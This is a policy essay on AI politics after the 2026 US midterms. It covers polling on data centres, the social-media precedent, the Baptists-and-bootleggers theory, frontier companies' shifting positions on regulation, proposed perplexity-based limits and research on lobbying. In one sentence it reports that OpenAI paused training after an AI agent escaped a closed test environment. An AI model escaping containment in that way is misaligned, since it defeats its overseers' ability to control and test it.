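The results differ more because of the questions than because of the voters. The first four questions ask for a single top issue, so voters name AI only if they rank it above the economy. The last two let voters call any number of issues important, and most chose more than one. In the NBC exit poll, 90 per cent called government corruption a crucial or major factor and 89 per cent the cost of living, compared with 56 per cent for AI and data centres.

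TrueDot tested the effect of question wording by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half first whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the follow-up only to people who said yes. In that half, 33 per cent said data centres had influenced them. OpenAI paid for the poll and gains if politicians think the issue is minor, but a random split is hard to slant, and polls by newspapers and broadcasters found similarly low shares of voters naming data centres as their top issue.

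A legislator might ignore a large majority if few of its members would change their vote over the issue. Suppose that 100,000 people vote in a district, and 70,000 of them favour a strict AI rule while 30,000 oppose it. If 1 per cent of the supporters would change their vote over the rule, a legislator who backs it gains 700 votes. If 5 per cent of the opponents would change theirs, perhaps because a local employer has told them that their jobs depend on it, the legislator loses 1,500, for a net loss of 800. But if 3 per cent of the supporters would change their vote, the legislator gains 2,100 and comes out 600 ahead, even though the number of people who favour the rule is the same.

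Opposition to data centres changed few votes among Republicans in the 2026 elections. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in exit polls did not want a data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Carson, who also leads a network of super PACs for AI safety, argues that a small number of intense voters is enough, since politics is "about stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues compare AI with gun safety and abortion, which have never been among most voters' top five issues but have enough single-issue supporters to swing elections. The comparison is partly fair, since three per cent of voters can decide a close race if they would otherwise have voted for the other side or stayed at home. But a lifelong Democrat who names AI as the top issue does not give a Democratic candidate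 an extra vote. The gun lobby's power came from voters who would punish their own party, and voters who care most about AI have not yet shown that they will do this.

### Was 2026 "the AI election"?

Shakeel Hashim, who edits *Transformer*, said before the vote that nobody would be able to credibly claim to have won or lost because of AI. After the Democrats' landslide, Hashim (2026) held to this view in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writing that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures.

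*Reason*, a libertarian magazine that supports data centres, took the opposite view. It pointed out that 3 per cent was a large share for an issue that hardly anyone would have named in 2024. Many voters who put the cost of living first were also angry about data centres, which they blamed for higher power bills. *Reason* conceded that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggested that this was because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the subject no longer set a Democrat apart. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to campaign on the issue, and a simple comparison of results cannot separate these explanations.

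Hashim's argument is the stronger one. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that Democrats led on almost every issue in the NBC exit poll, so they would probably have won even if nobody had mentioned AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also call AI's effect on the congressional races unclear in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, although they write for the Center for AI Safety, which would have reason to claim the victory.

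Politicians act on what they believe moved voters, though, and campaigns behaved as if AI had moved them. The Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in the guidance it posts online for allied groups in almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. Hashim now thinks strong federal legislation is much more likely than before the vote, even though AI did not decide the result.

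The larger difficulty for anyone hoping for safety-motivated restrictions is that the anger was more about electricity bills than harms from AI. Lundry calls 2026 an "affordability election" in which data centres were the part that voters could see. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23 per cent chose higher electricity bills and 15 per cent chose harms from AI. A politician can satisfy the first group by making companies pay for their own power, without restricting their models. Newton adds that companies refused a site can build in another state or country. Some campaigns did use the safety argument, including a Montana advertisement in which Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, warned that AI might cause human extinction. But voters who mainly want lower bills have no particular reason to care whether developers must test their models before release.

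### Building a constituency for AI

Supporters of AI think they can still change public opinion. A 2026 essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, concedes that hostile voters can slow AI through moratoriums on data centres, special taxes and refused permits. It proposes countering them with a "pro-AI majority" of people who gain from AI, drawn from groups that agree on little else.

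The polling firm Echelon Insights sorted Americans into seven "tribes" by their views of 13 industries. Two of the tribes already like AI: the "Aggressive Deployers" (13 per cent of the electorate) and the mostly Republican "Center-Right Abundance" group (17 per cent). College-educated suburban voters in the "Center-Left Abundance" group make up another 12 per cent, and slightly more of them dislike AI than like it. Winning everyone in these three groups would give supporters of AI 42 per cent of the electorate. For a bare majority, they would also need about 44 per cent of "Passive Youth", a sceptical but not hostile group that makes up 18 per cent.

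The essay proposes winning these voters over by stressing that AI spreads ability to more people. In the largest field study it cites, customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 per cent more issues an hour. The least skilled gained 34 per cent and the most skilled almost nothing. The essay therefore recommends a policy it calls "diffusionism", which means giving as many people as possible access to AI and offering communities visible local benefits to persuade them to accept data centres. It warns that the chance to do so will not last indefinitely.

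There is evidence that opinion can change. When the Rainey Center told voters that modern data centres recycle their water, support rose by a net 31 points. But survey respondents hear such a message without a rebuttal. In the same research, 61 per cent still wanted Congress to turn a voluntary pledge on data centres into binding law.

The problem Olson described also applies to the essay's argument. Someone who saves a few hours a month with an AI assistant has only a small stake, and is no more likely to attend a council meeting to defend data centres than a neighbour is to lobby for a safety rule. The companies would have to pay for the organising, as they already do. The best customer-support agents, whose advantage over beginners shrank, may not count themselves among the winners. People can also like AI and still want rules for it, so a larger pro-AI constituency would threaten moratoriums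 on data centres more than requirements to test models.

### The precedent of social media

Newton's column is mostly a warning to his own side. From 2018 Congress spent about four years being "performatively furious" at social media companies. Legislators summoned Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, to testify. A former employee, Frances Haugen, gave them tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, and a congressional investigation of the companies' market power produced a 450-page report and a package of bills. Congress banned TikTok, but nobody enforced the ban. It passed no comprehensive privacy law, no new antitrust law and no reform of Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Kids Online Safety Act has stalled since its introduction four years ago.

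Schwarz (2026), in *There's one redesign that could change everything about digital politics*, reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google negligent for designing their platforms in ways that harmed children. State attorneys general later obtained a settlement from Meta worth about $17 billion, which included some of the time limits and notification curfews for teenagers that Congress had never passed. So public anger eventually had consequences for the companies, but only after years of harm. A similar delay would matter far more for a harm that no court could repair.

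Newton blames the failure in Congress first on the lack of a clear goal, since legislators never agreed on what "safe" social media would mean. Another reason is that politicians who lead diffuse groups get publicity from questioning an unpopular executive whether or not a law follows, and few voters check afterwards. A candidate who spares citizens the work of organising may therefore have no interest in getting a law passed.

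Some of the same weaknesses have already appeared with AI. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the column also warns that Democrats have no fallback if a filibuster or a veto stops their bill, and that the industry's critics work separately. The more than 800 local groups fighting data centres, the parents of children harmed by chatbots, and the safety super PACs rarely talk to one another. Democrats who won in November also want different things, from bans on data centres to modest disclosure rules. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), one party insider says, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark."

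Legislators have settled on a goal for frontier AI faster than they did for social media. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three serious bills with similar structures were before Congress by early December. Local officials can also refuse a data centre without waiting for Washington, a power they never had over Facebook. Opposition to data centres may also last longer, because voters who blame them for high electricity prices get a new electricity bill every month. Voters get no such regular reminder about the models themselves, so rules for models depend more on politicians staying interested between elections.

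## The view that a divided industry will let some safety rules pass

A rule needs less sustained attention from politicians if part of the industry wants it too. People who hold the third view accept that the AI companies could block most strict rules by acting together, but doubt that they will, because a rule that burdens one firm heavily may have little effect on its competitor, or even help it. They therefore expect legislators to pass the safety-motivated restrictions that some leading companies support, but not rules that all of them oppose.

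### Baptists and bootleggers

This forecast draws on a theory by the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review federal agencies' proposed regulations. He thought many of them were needlessly expensive and expected companies to agree, but some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of them.

Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained this with laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors must close that day. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought such alliances do best when the public already worries about the problem. The industry gets protection from competition, while citizens believe the rule serves only the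 public interest.

In AI policy, the Baptists would be safety advocates who fear a catastrophe, and the bootlegger would be a company that gains from the rule the advocates want. The company would help pass the rule and have a reason to defend it after most voters had lost interest. Yandle argued that reformers can rarely remove a regulation while both groups still support it.

He also described how such alliances break up. Regulation protected AT&T's telephone monopoly but kept the company out of other markets. Microwave, satellite and computer technology, some of which AT&T had invented, then made those markets more attractive than its monopoly. AI changes faster than telephony did, so a company may stop supporting a rule as soon as the company changes how it trains models.

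Yandle later called his original theory crude in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, though other scholars had by then applied it to subjects from antitrust to the North American trade agreement. In *Bootleggers & Baptists*, Dudley (2018) tested the theory against her own years in government. She found the pattern everywhere, but the moral arguments that won varied greatly between administrations. Companies' interest in an AI rule may therefore stay the same while the public case for it has to change with the party in power.

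### Raising rivals' costs

Bootleggers gain because the law shuts down their competitors. A company can also gain from a rule that costs its competitors more than it costs the company. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Suppose a law makes every AI developer, whatever its size, spend $20 million a year on testing, paperwork and audits.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share if firms under $500 million are exempt |
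|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $50 million | 40% | 0% |

The firm with $50 billion would hardly notice the cost, and the firm with $50 million would probably close. But the large firm does not automatically profit from this. If it picks up half of the small firm's sales and keeps 40 cents of each dollar as profit, it gains $10 million a year and pays $20 million. In general, a large firm profits from the rule only if

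n × R × s × m > C

where n is the number of rivals that close, R the revenue of each, s the share of that revenue that the large firm picks up, m its profit margin and C its own compliance cost. With these numbers, at least three small rivals have to close.

The calculation changes if the small firm might grow into a big one. Suppose it has a 2 per cent chance of eventually taking $5 billion a year in sales from the large firm. At the same margin, the large firm would lose $2 billion a year in profit, so removing the threat is worth $40 million a year, twice the cost of complying. The motive to shut out small firms is therefore strongest where leading companies expect their next serious competitor to start small. In frontier AI, the competitors that matter most today are other very large companies, and $20 million is trivial for them too.

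A rule's requirements can matter more than its administrative cost. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the models. If a rule required developers to withdraw a dangerous model after release, a company that runs its models on its own servers could comply at little cost, but an open-weight developer could not, because other people would already have copies.

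### Why some frontier companies want rules

Some executives say the danger is real. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worked on AI's risks since 2016. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of those risks depends on what developers and governments choose to do. He calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants companies to slow down enough to get through the present stage safely.

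A company that believes this may still be unwilling to slow down alone. Suppose that a pause for safety work is worth $1 billion to each of two equal companies, because it makes an expensive accident less likely. A company that pauses alone loses $3 billion, mostly to its competitor, which leaves it $2 billion worse off overall. If both pause, customers have nowhere else to go, so each company loses only $0.5 billion and ends up $0.5 billion better off. Both companies will therefore support a rule that makes them both pause, even though neither would pause without it. So a company that asks for rules while racing ahead may be sincere.

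In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, make this argument. They say that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules, and that OpenAI bore "a real competitive cost" when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment.

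Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to support some safety rules. After an accident, a court may have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and meeting a detailed legal standard gives the developer some evidence that it did. Customers such as banks and hospitals cannot easily test a frontier model themselves, so an outside audit makes it easier for them to buy one. Amodei claims that competition for employees also spreads good practices. When Anthropic hires someone who chose it for a particular safety practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

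Customers do not want every kind of caution, though. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported in September 2026 that the two companies' pledges to slow down had worried some start-ups that buy their models. A delay hurts customers that have planned products around the next model. Companies thus have more commercial reason to support rules on testing and disclosure than rules that delay releases.

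### Why other companies do not

Open-weight developers have the most to lose from rules that hold a developer responsible for what happens after release. They have had some success in avoiding such rules. Yew and Judge (2025) recount in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and that the final law exempts much of it.

Investors in start-ups worry instead about anything that makes it harder to start or grow a company. A venture capital firm owns parts of many young companies and makes most of its money from the few that become large, so such obstacles lower the value of all its holdings together. Exempting small firms helps only partly, because investors hope those firms will outgrow the exemption. Many start-ups also build their products on free models from bigger companies and would lose them if those companies stopped publishing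 weights.

### Four companies' positions since 2023

In May 2023, Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke those licences. Three weeks later Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a manifesto, *Why AI will save the world*, in which he told people to stop "freaking out" about AI (Guzman, 2023). He applied Yandle's theory to AI regulation. The bootleggers, in his account, were the executives of large AI companies, who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). Andreessen wanted those companies to build as fast as they could, provided that they did not achieve regulatory capture.

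Andreessen Horowitz has kept to this position. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports that by July 2026 the two founders were funding Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants one national framework to override state AI laws and works to defeat legislators who push for tougher rules. The technology writer Mike Masnick (2026) doubts that the firm represents small companies, since Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years.

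OpenAI has gone back and forth on regulation. In 2023 it told the US government that methods for assessing AI risk were "nascent" and that officials should help develop them. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous, though he had asked for something close to that two years earlier. Brockman became a main funder of Leading the Future alongside Andreessen and Horowitz. Then, in September 2026, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

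Anthropic has moved more steadily towards binding rules. In 2023 it published a voluntary policy that required stronger safeguards as its models reached set levels of capability. In a 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei warned against legislating "too prescriptively, too early", though Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a narrower California law. Amodei now wants federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states may exceed, whereas Leading the Future wants it to replace state rules.

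Meta spent most of the period defending open release. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a manifesto for open-source AI. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, opposed SB 1047 and asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill. Meta's interests have since become more mixed. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, a frontier model whose weights it keeps private, and three days later it published the weights of another model that runs on two desktop computers. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) describes Meta as having one model to sell and one to give away. If Muse Wonder becomes a large business, Meta will have less to lose from rules that burden open-weight developers.

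### The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. The companies could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but before each increase they would have to show that they had enough safeguards.

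The proposed measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. While a model trains on a large body of text, developers record the probability that it gives to each piece of text that actually comes next. The average of −ln(probability) is the model's loss, and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right continuation a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower scores mean better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own scores eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

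Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss describes a model only after the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code, so a limit on loss would miss much of what makes it capable. Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily game such a limit, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not count.

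The choice of measure also affects which companies a limit restricts most. A limit on loss would hold back a company that is strong in the first stage of training and leave more room for one that is strong in the second. Companies that sincerely want a limit can therefore disagree over the measure, and legislators cannot easily tell a technical objection from a commercial one.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The two companies agree that some limits are needed, but a bill would have to answer all three questions to make those limits enforceable.

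### Do safety rules entrench large firms?

Andreessen's charge has supporters inside the industry. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly and give a few firms power over public policy. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that he also praised Anthropic's business. Lonsdale would presumably profit if rules protected Anthropic, so his criticism carries more weight than a competitor's would.

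The usual reply is that lawmakers can exempt small firms, as recent proposals do. State AI laws do this with thresholds based on revenue or computing power. In the invented example, an exemption below $500 million cuts the smallest firm's burden from 40 per cent of revenue to nothing. The EU's privacy law, which hurt small firms more than large ones, applied to companies of almost every size.

Exemptions by size move the heaviest burden to the firms just above the line, such as the one in the example that would pay 4 per cent of its revenue. These medium-sized firms are also the most likely to challenge the leaders. The exemptions do nothing for start-ups that depend on a large company's open weights, which helps explain why the AI Alliance asked for exceptions based on how a developer releases a model.

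Opponents of rules for developers often propose regulating the uses of AI instead, but this can be harder on small firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a theoretical model of a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and specialists that adapt it for particular tasks. Rules on the specialists alone may burden "the little guy", while rules on the builder alone may leave specialists free to sell risky products. In the theoretical model, a weak rule on specialists alone can reduce safety, and rules on both can improve it.

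If safety rules mainly protected the leading companies, those companies should have welcomed SB 1047, which covered only the most expensive models. Instead, OpenAI and Meta's alliance fought it, and Anthropic gave it only qualified support. Brockman has since put money into a campaign against strict state laws. Badly drafted rules do risk entrenching the leaders, but most of the largest companies have not acted as if they expected to profit from that.

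### The charge that "safety" keeps regulation away

Yew and Judge make nearly the opposite accusation. They borrow the law professor Tim Wu's idea that a company can use technology to reduce the burden of law, either by avoiding existing rules or by changing future ones. They argue that AI companies use safety research to change future rules. The companies first present tests of dangerous abilities as rigorous enough to support their voluntary commitments, then describe the science behind the tests as too young to support binding law. Governments and universities respond by funding more research on testing, which makes the voluntary system look more respectable.

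Yew and Judge compare this arrangement with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated and so had a reason to give high ratings. They also quote Anthropic's 2023 assurance that its safety policy would not alter current uses of its model, Claude. A critical essay, *AI Safety* (2024), makes a related complaint about the EU's AI Act. The first draft, in 2021, used "safety" mostly to mean the safety of people, but by the end of 2023 the wording had shifted towards the safety of AI itself. The essay suggests this shift pushed everyday harms to people into the background.

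The argument has some force because the companies did say that testing was too immature for strict law while relying on it themselves. But Yew and Judge say they do not claim that the safety methods fail, and their evidence is more about what companies said than about rules the companies prevented. Anthropic's position has also changed since they wrote, because Amodei now wants testing and auditing written into law. OpenAI's proposed limits fit Yew and Judge's account better, because AI companies would agree on them and no outside body would have a defined role.

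A weak federal law would justify both accusations if it required only what the leading companies already do and overrode stricter state laws, because it would add costs for newcomers and prevent tougher rules. Whether a company wants federal law to set a minimum or replace state rules is therefore more informative than whether it says it supports regulation.

### Telling sincere support from strategic support

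A legislator can use a company's support for a rule without trusting its motives. Those motives still matter, because a company that backs a rule only for its own advantage will turn against it once the advantage is gone. The best evidence of a company's motives is how it acts when caution hurts its business.

Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and its methods for making the model behave as intended. Amodei calls this delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. The shorter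 wait fits both a sincere company that fears falling behind and one making a token gesture. Investors don't appear to have expected the delay to hurt Anthropic, though one morning's share price is weak evidence. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, was openly sarcastic about an executive who fears the speed of a technology he is building.

OpenAI also put itself at a disadvantage when it published its perplexity scores, which showed competitors where it stood. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for publishing them even though doing so really hurt it, and quoted the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's remark that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic. Anthropic published its own curve four days after the article.

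The design of the rules a company supports is further evidence of its motives. A company trying to raise rivals' costs should oppose exemptions for small firms and prefer requirements that it alone already meets. Support for a particular bill also counts for more than support for regulation in general, because a bill would impose specific costs on the company. By that standard, OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 was poor and Anthropic's was better, though Anthropic also asked for changes that made SB 1047 less strict.

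Companies do not have a single motive, however. Altman told the *New York Times* in November 2026 that he and Brockman agree that handing control to AI would be a terrible idea but differ on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Brockman has signed a call for limits on superintelligence and paid for Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against legislators who want tougher AI rules. Anthropic restricted its political gift to policy education. Brockman's sincerity will be easier to judge when a member of Congress sponsors a bill with a fixed limit, an outside checker and a penalty, and Leading the Future must decide whether to spend against that member.

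## Does lobbying money decide policy?

Political scientists and economists have tested for decades whether money turns into policy, mostly at the American federal level, and have found the link hard to show. People who expect the AI companies to defeat strict rules assume that link exists. In the most representative study of lobbying in Washington, the side that spent more won only about half the time. Money helps more when a group wants a meeting with a legislator, a change in the details of a rule, or no change at all.

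### Ninety-eight fights in Washington

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) studied typical lobbying issues, whereas most well-known stories about lobbying come from dramatic cases. The researchers drew a random sample of organisations from the reports that lobbyists must file with Congress, with the most active organisations the most likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. The 98 issues ranged from trade with China to what Medicaid pays for social workers in nursing facilities. Between 1999 and 2002 the researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They grouped everyone involved in an issue into "sides" that wanted the same outcome, and followed each issue for about four years.

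Existing policy usually stayed in place. Of the 98 issues, 68 had seen no policy change after two years and 58 had seen none after four. When policy did change, it usually changed a great deal. Of the 40 issues with some change after four years, 27 had changed a great deal and 13 modestly.

Money hardly separated the winners from the losers.

| Resource | Issues compared | How often the side with more of it won |
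|---|---|---|
| Recent government officials working as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
| Members | 64 | 53% |
| Lobbying expenditure | 64 | 52% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| Allies at the top of government, such as party leaders | 31 | 45% |

According to its publisher, *Lobbying and Policy Change* found that resources explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns. But with only 64 issues, chance alone could move the richer side's share of wins by about 12 points either way, so the table doesn't rule out a real advantage of 60 to 40 for that side.

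In 1999 telephone companies set out to abolish a 3 per cent federal tax on phone bills, and failed despite having money, popular support and no organised opponents. The tax dated from 1898 and had helped pay for the Spanish-American War. The companies paid for the whole campaign, recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations, and hired a former White House counsel. Only two members of the House voted against the bill, but the Senate had other priorities and the session ran out. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone.

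### Why the richer side does not win more often

Rich groups often have poor allies. The telephone companies needed consumer groups because legislators would not have trusted a campaign of telephone companies alone. Across the 98 issues, a group's resources were only weakly related to those of its allies. Everyone on a side gets the same result, so wealth cannot predict success very well when rich and poor groups share a side.

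Opponents also respond to each other. If both sides in a fight matched each other's spending dollar for dollar, an observer could not use that spending to predict the winner, even though a side that stopped spending would probably lose. The 52 per cent figure is therefore no evidence that AI companies could give up lobbying without harm.

A third reason is that existing policy is already shaped by earlier lobbying. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of student loans, a programme in which banks collected fees while the federal government guaranteed repayment. Bankers are better organised than students, and the programme already reflected that, so the next proposal to change it could favour either side.

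Money helped a side most when it only had to block a change for a while. One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. The richer side succeeded on 6 of the 7 issues where it wanted to keep the existing policy, but on only 5 of the 12 where it wanted change. In a statistical model of all the issues, moving from a weak position in resources to a strong one raised the chance of success after two years from 76 to 94 per cent for defenders of the status quo, and from 17 to 32 per cent for groups seeking change. After four years, greater resources gave groups seeking change almost no advantage.

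The type of opponent mattered too. Business won 9 of its 11 fights with labour unions, but only 9 of 16 against alliances of citizen groups with unions or professional associations. Safety advocates may therefore gain more from allying with different kinds of groups than from extra money, though 16 fights are too few to be sure. The evidence is also old, since the interviews ended in 2002, before super PACs existed. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues are revisiting the same issues to see whether business has since gained on citizen groups.

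### Whose preferences become law

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page asked whose wishes predict policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes. For each change, they estimated support among Americans at the median income and at the 90th percentile, scored the balance of organised groups for and against it, and recorded whether it happened within four years.

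The views of average citizens, affluent citizens and organised groups each predicted policy when taken alone. When Gilens and Page put all three into one model, the estimated effect of average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while affluent citizens kept an effect of 0.76 and organised groups one of 0.56. Several news reports took this to mean the United States was an oligarchy, a conclusion Gilens and Page did not draw.

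Critics have found serious problems with the comparison between the two income groups. Average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to estimate each group's separate effect on policy. The correlation between their preferences was 0.94, or 0.78 after a correction for survey error. In simulations with the same overlap, the estimates showed essentially no effect for average citizens more than a fifth of the time, even though their true effect was 0.4. On the 185 questions where the two groups leaned in opposite directions, average citizens got their way 47 per cent of the time. The full model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

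The criticism mostly does not affect the finding about organised groups, although Gilens and Page found that business groups as a whole had more influence than mass-membership groups mainly because there were more business groups.

In the survey data, too, even large majorities often failed to get the policy changes they wanted. When at least 80 per cent of middle-income Americans favoured a change, it happened 47 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent when the same share of affluent Americans did. The large majorities who want more regulation of AI should expect about the same odds, unless a politician or an organised group acts on their support.

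The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that the two studies can be reconciled if a few entrenched groups at the top shape policy while the total sums spent on each side cancel out. But Baumgartner and colleagues tested a similar idea by counting how many of each side's members appeared in *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies. The count had no relation to success, partly because the famous lobbies often fought each other. The studies more likely differ because one sampled the prominent proposals that pollsters ask about, while the other sampled the issues lobbyists work on, many of which no pollster would raise.

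### Small changes in the odds can still pay

If money rarely decides the outcome, the size of the stakes can explain why companies keep spending it, the economist Karam Kang (2015) found in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*. Kang studied 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008. She followed individual provisions instead of whole bills because provisions can move from one bill to another. A tax credit for solar energy, for instance, failed as part of an energy bill and then became law in the bank rescue package. Congress enacted 45 of the 538 policies, and more than 70 per cent never reached the floor of either chamber.

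Lobbying reports show how much a company spends in total but not how much it spends on each policy. Kang therefore built a model in which four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) choose how much to spend on each policy, based on what the policy is worth to them and what their rivals will do. She then estimated the spending that best fitted the record. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points. A coalition lobbying alone would have to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 points, and competing lobbies cancelled about a fifth of one another's effect.

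Yet a policy was worth more than $500 million on average to a coalition that cared about it. A 1.2-point gain in the chance of winning $500 million is worth

0.012 × $500 million = $6 million

which is twice the $3 million that it costs. Across all the policies, Kang estimated an average return of 137 to 152 per cent. If a rule on frontier models would cost a company $5 billion, the same shift in the odds would be worth $60 million. The company would be wise to lobby hard even if it expected to change almost nothing, so a large lobbying budget is better evidence of how much a company has at stake than of how often it wins.

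These estimates depend on the model being roughly right. Kang left environmental groups out of the lobbying contest she modeled and studied one industry in one Congress. In her summary, *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, she adds that lobbying may keep some policies off the agenda, and she leaves its effect on the content of legislation for future research. Her estimate of lobbying's effect may therefore be too low, because it would miss bills that lobbying kept from being introduced.

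Lobbying seems to work better for preventing losses than for securing gains. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes an analysis of lobbying on the climate bill that Congress considered in 2009. The analysis found that firms expecting to lose from the bill lobbied significantly more effectively than firms expecting to gain.

### What money buys directly

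Researchers cannot easily tell whether a donation wins a legislator's support or rewards support that already existed. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) addressed this problem with a field experiment. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet members who lived in the district and had donated to campaigns. It randomly chose which offices to tell that the visitors were donors, and described them to the rest only as constituents. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

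The donors in the experiment were not famous or especially rich. Kalla and Broockman, who ran it, point out that if ordinary donors get better access to legislators, large donors probably get much better access. But their experiment measured meetings, and a legislator can listen to a donor and then vote the other way.

Officials do not favour donors in everything. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public-records requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. This is compatible with donors getting more meetings, because officials must by law answer records requests but can decline meetings. Money probably matters most where officials can choose whom to hear.

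Businesses also have better connections in government. In the 98-issue study, the average business had 0.9 recently departed officials lobbying for it, compared with 0.2 for the average citizen group, and about twice as many allies among party leaders and in the White House. These connections let a company explain a technical problem to the person drafting a clause, or learn early that a bill is coming. High-level allies did not predict victory, possibly because the other side usually has powerful allies too when a question is prominent.

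### Influence over agency rules

After Congress passes a law, agencies often write the detailed requirements. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared more than 30 such rules with the nearly 1,700 comments submitted on them. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but not in the direction that others wanted.

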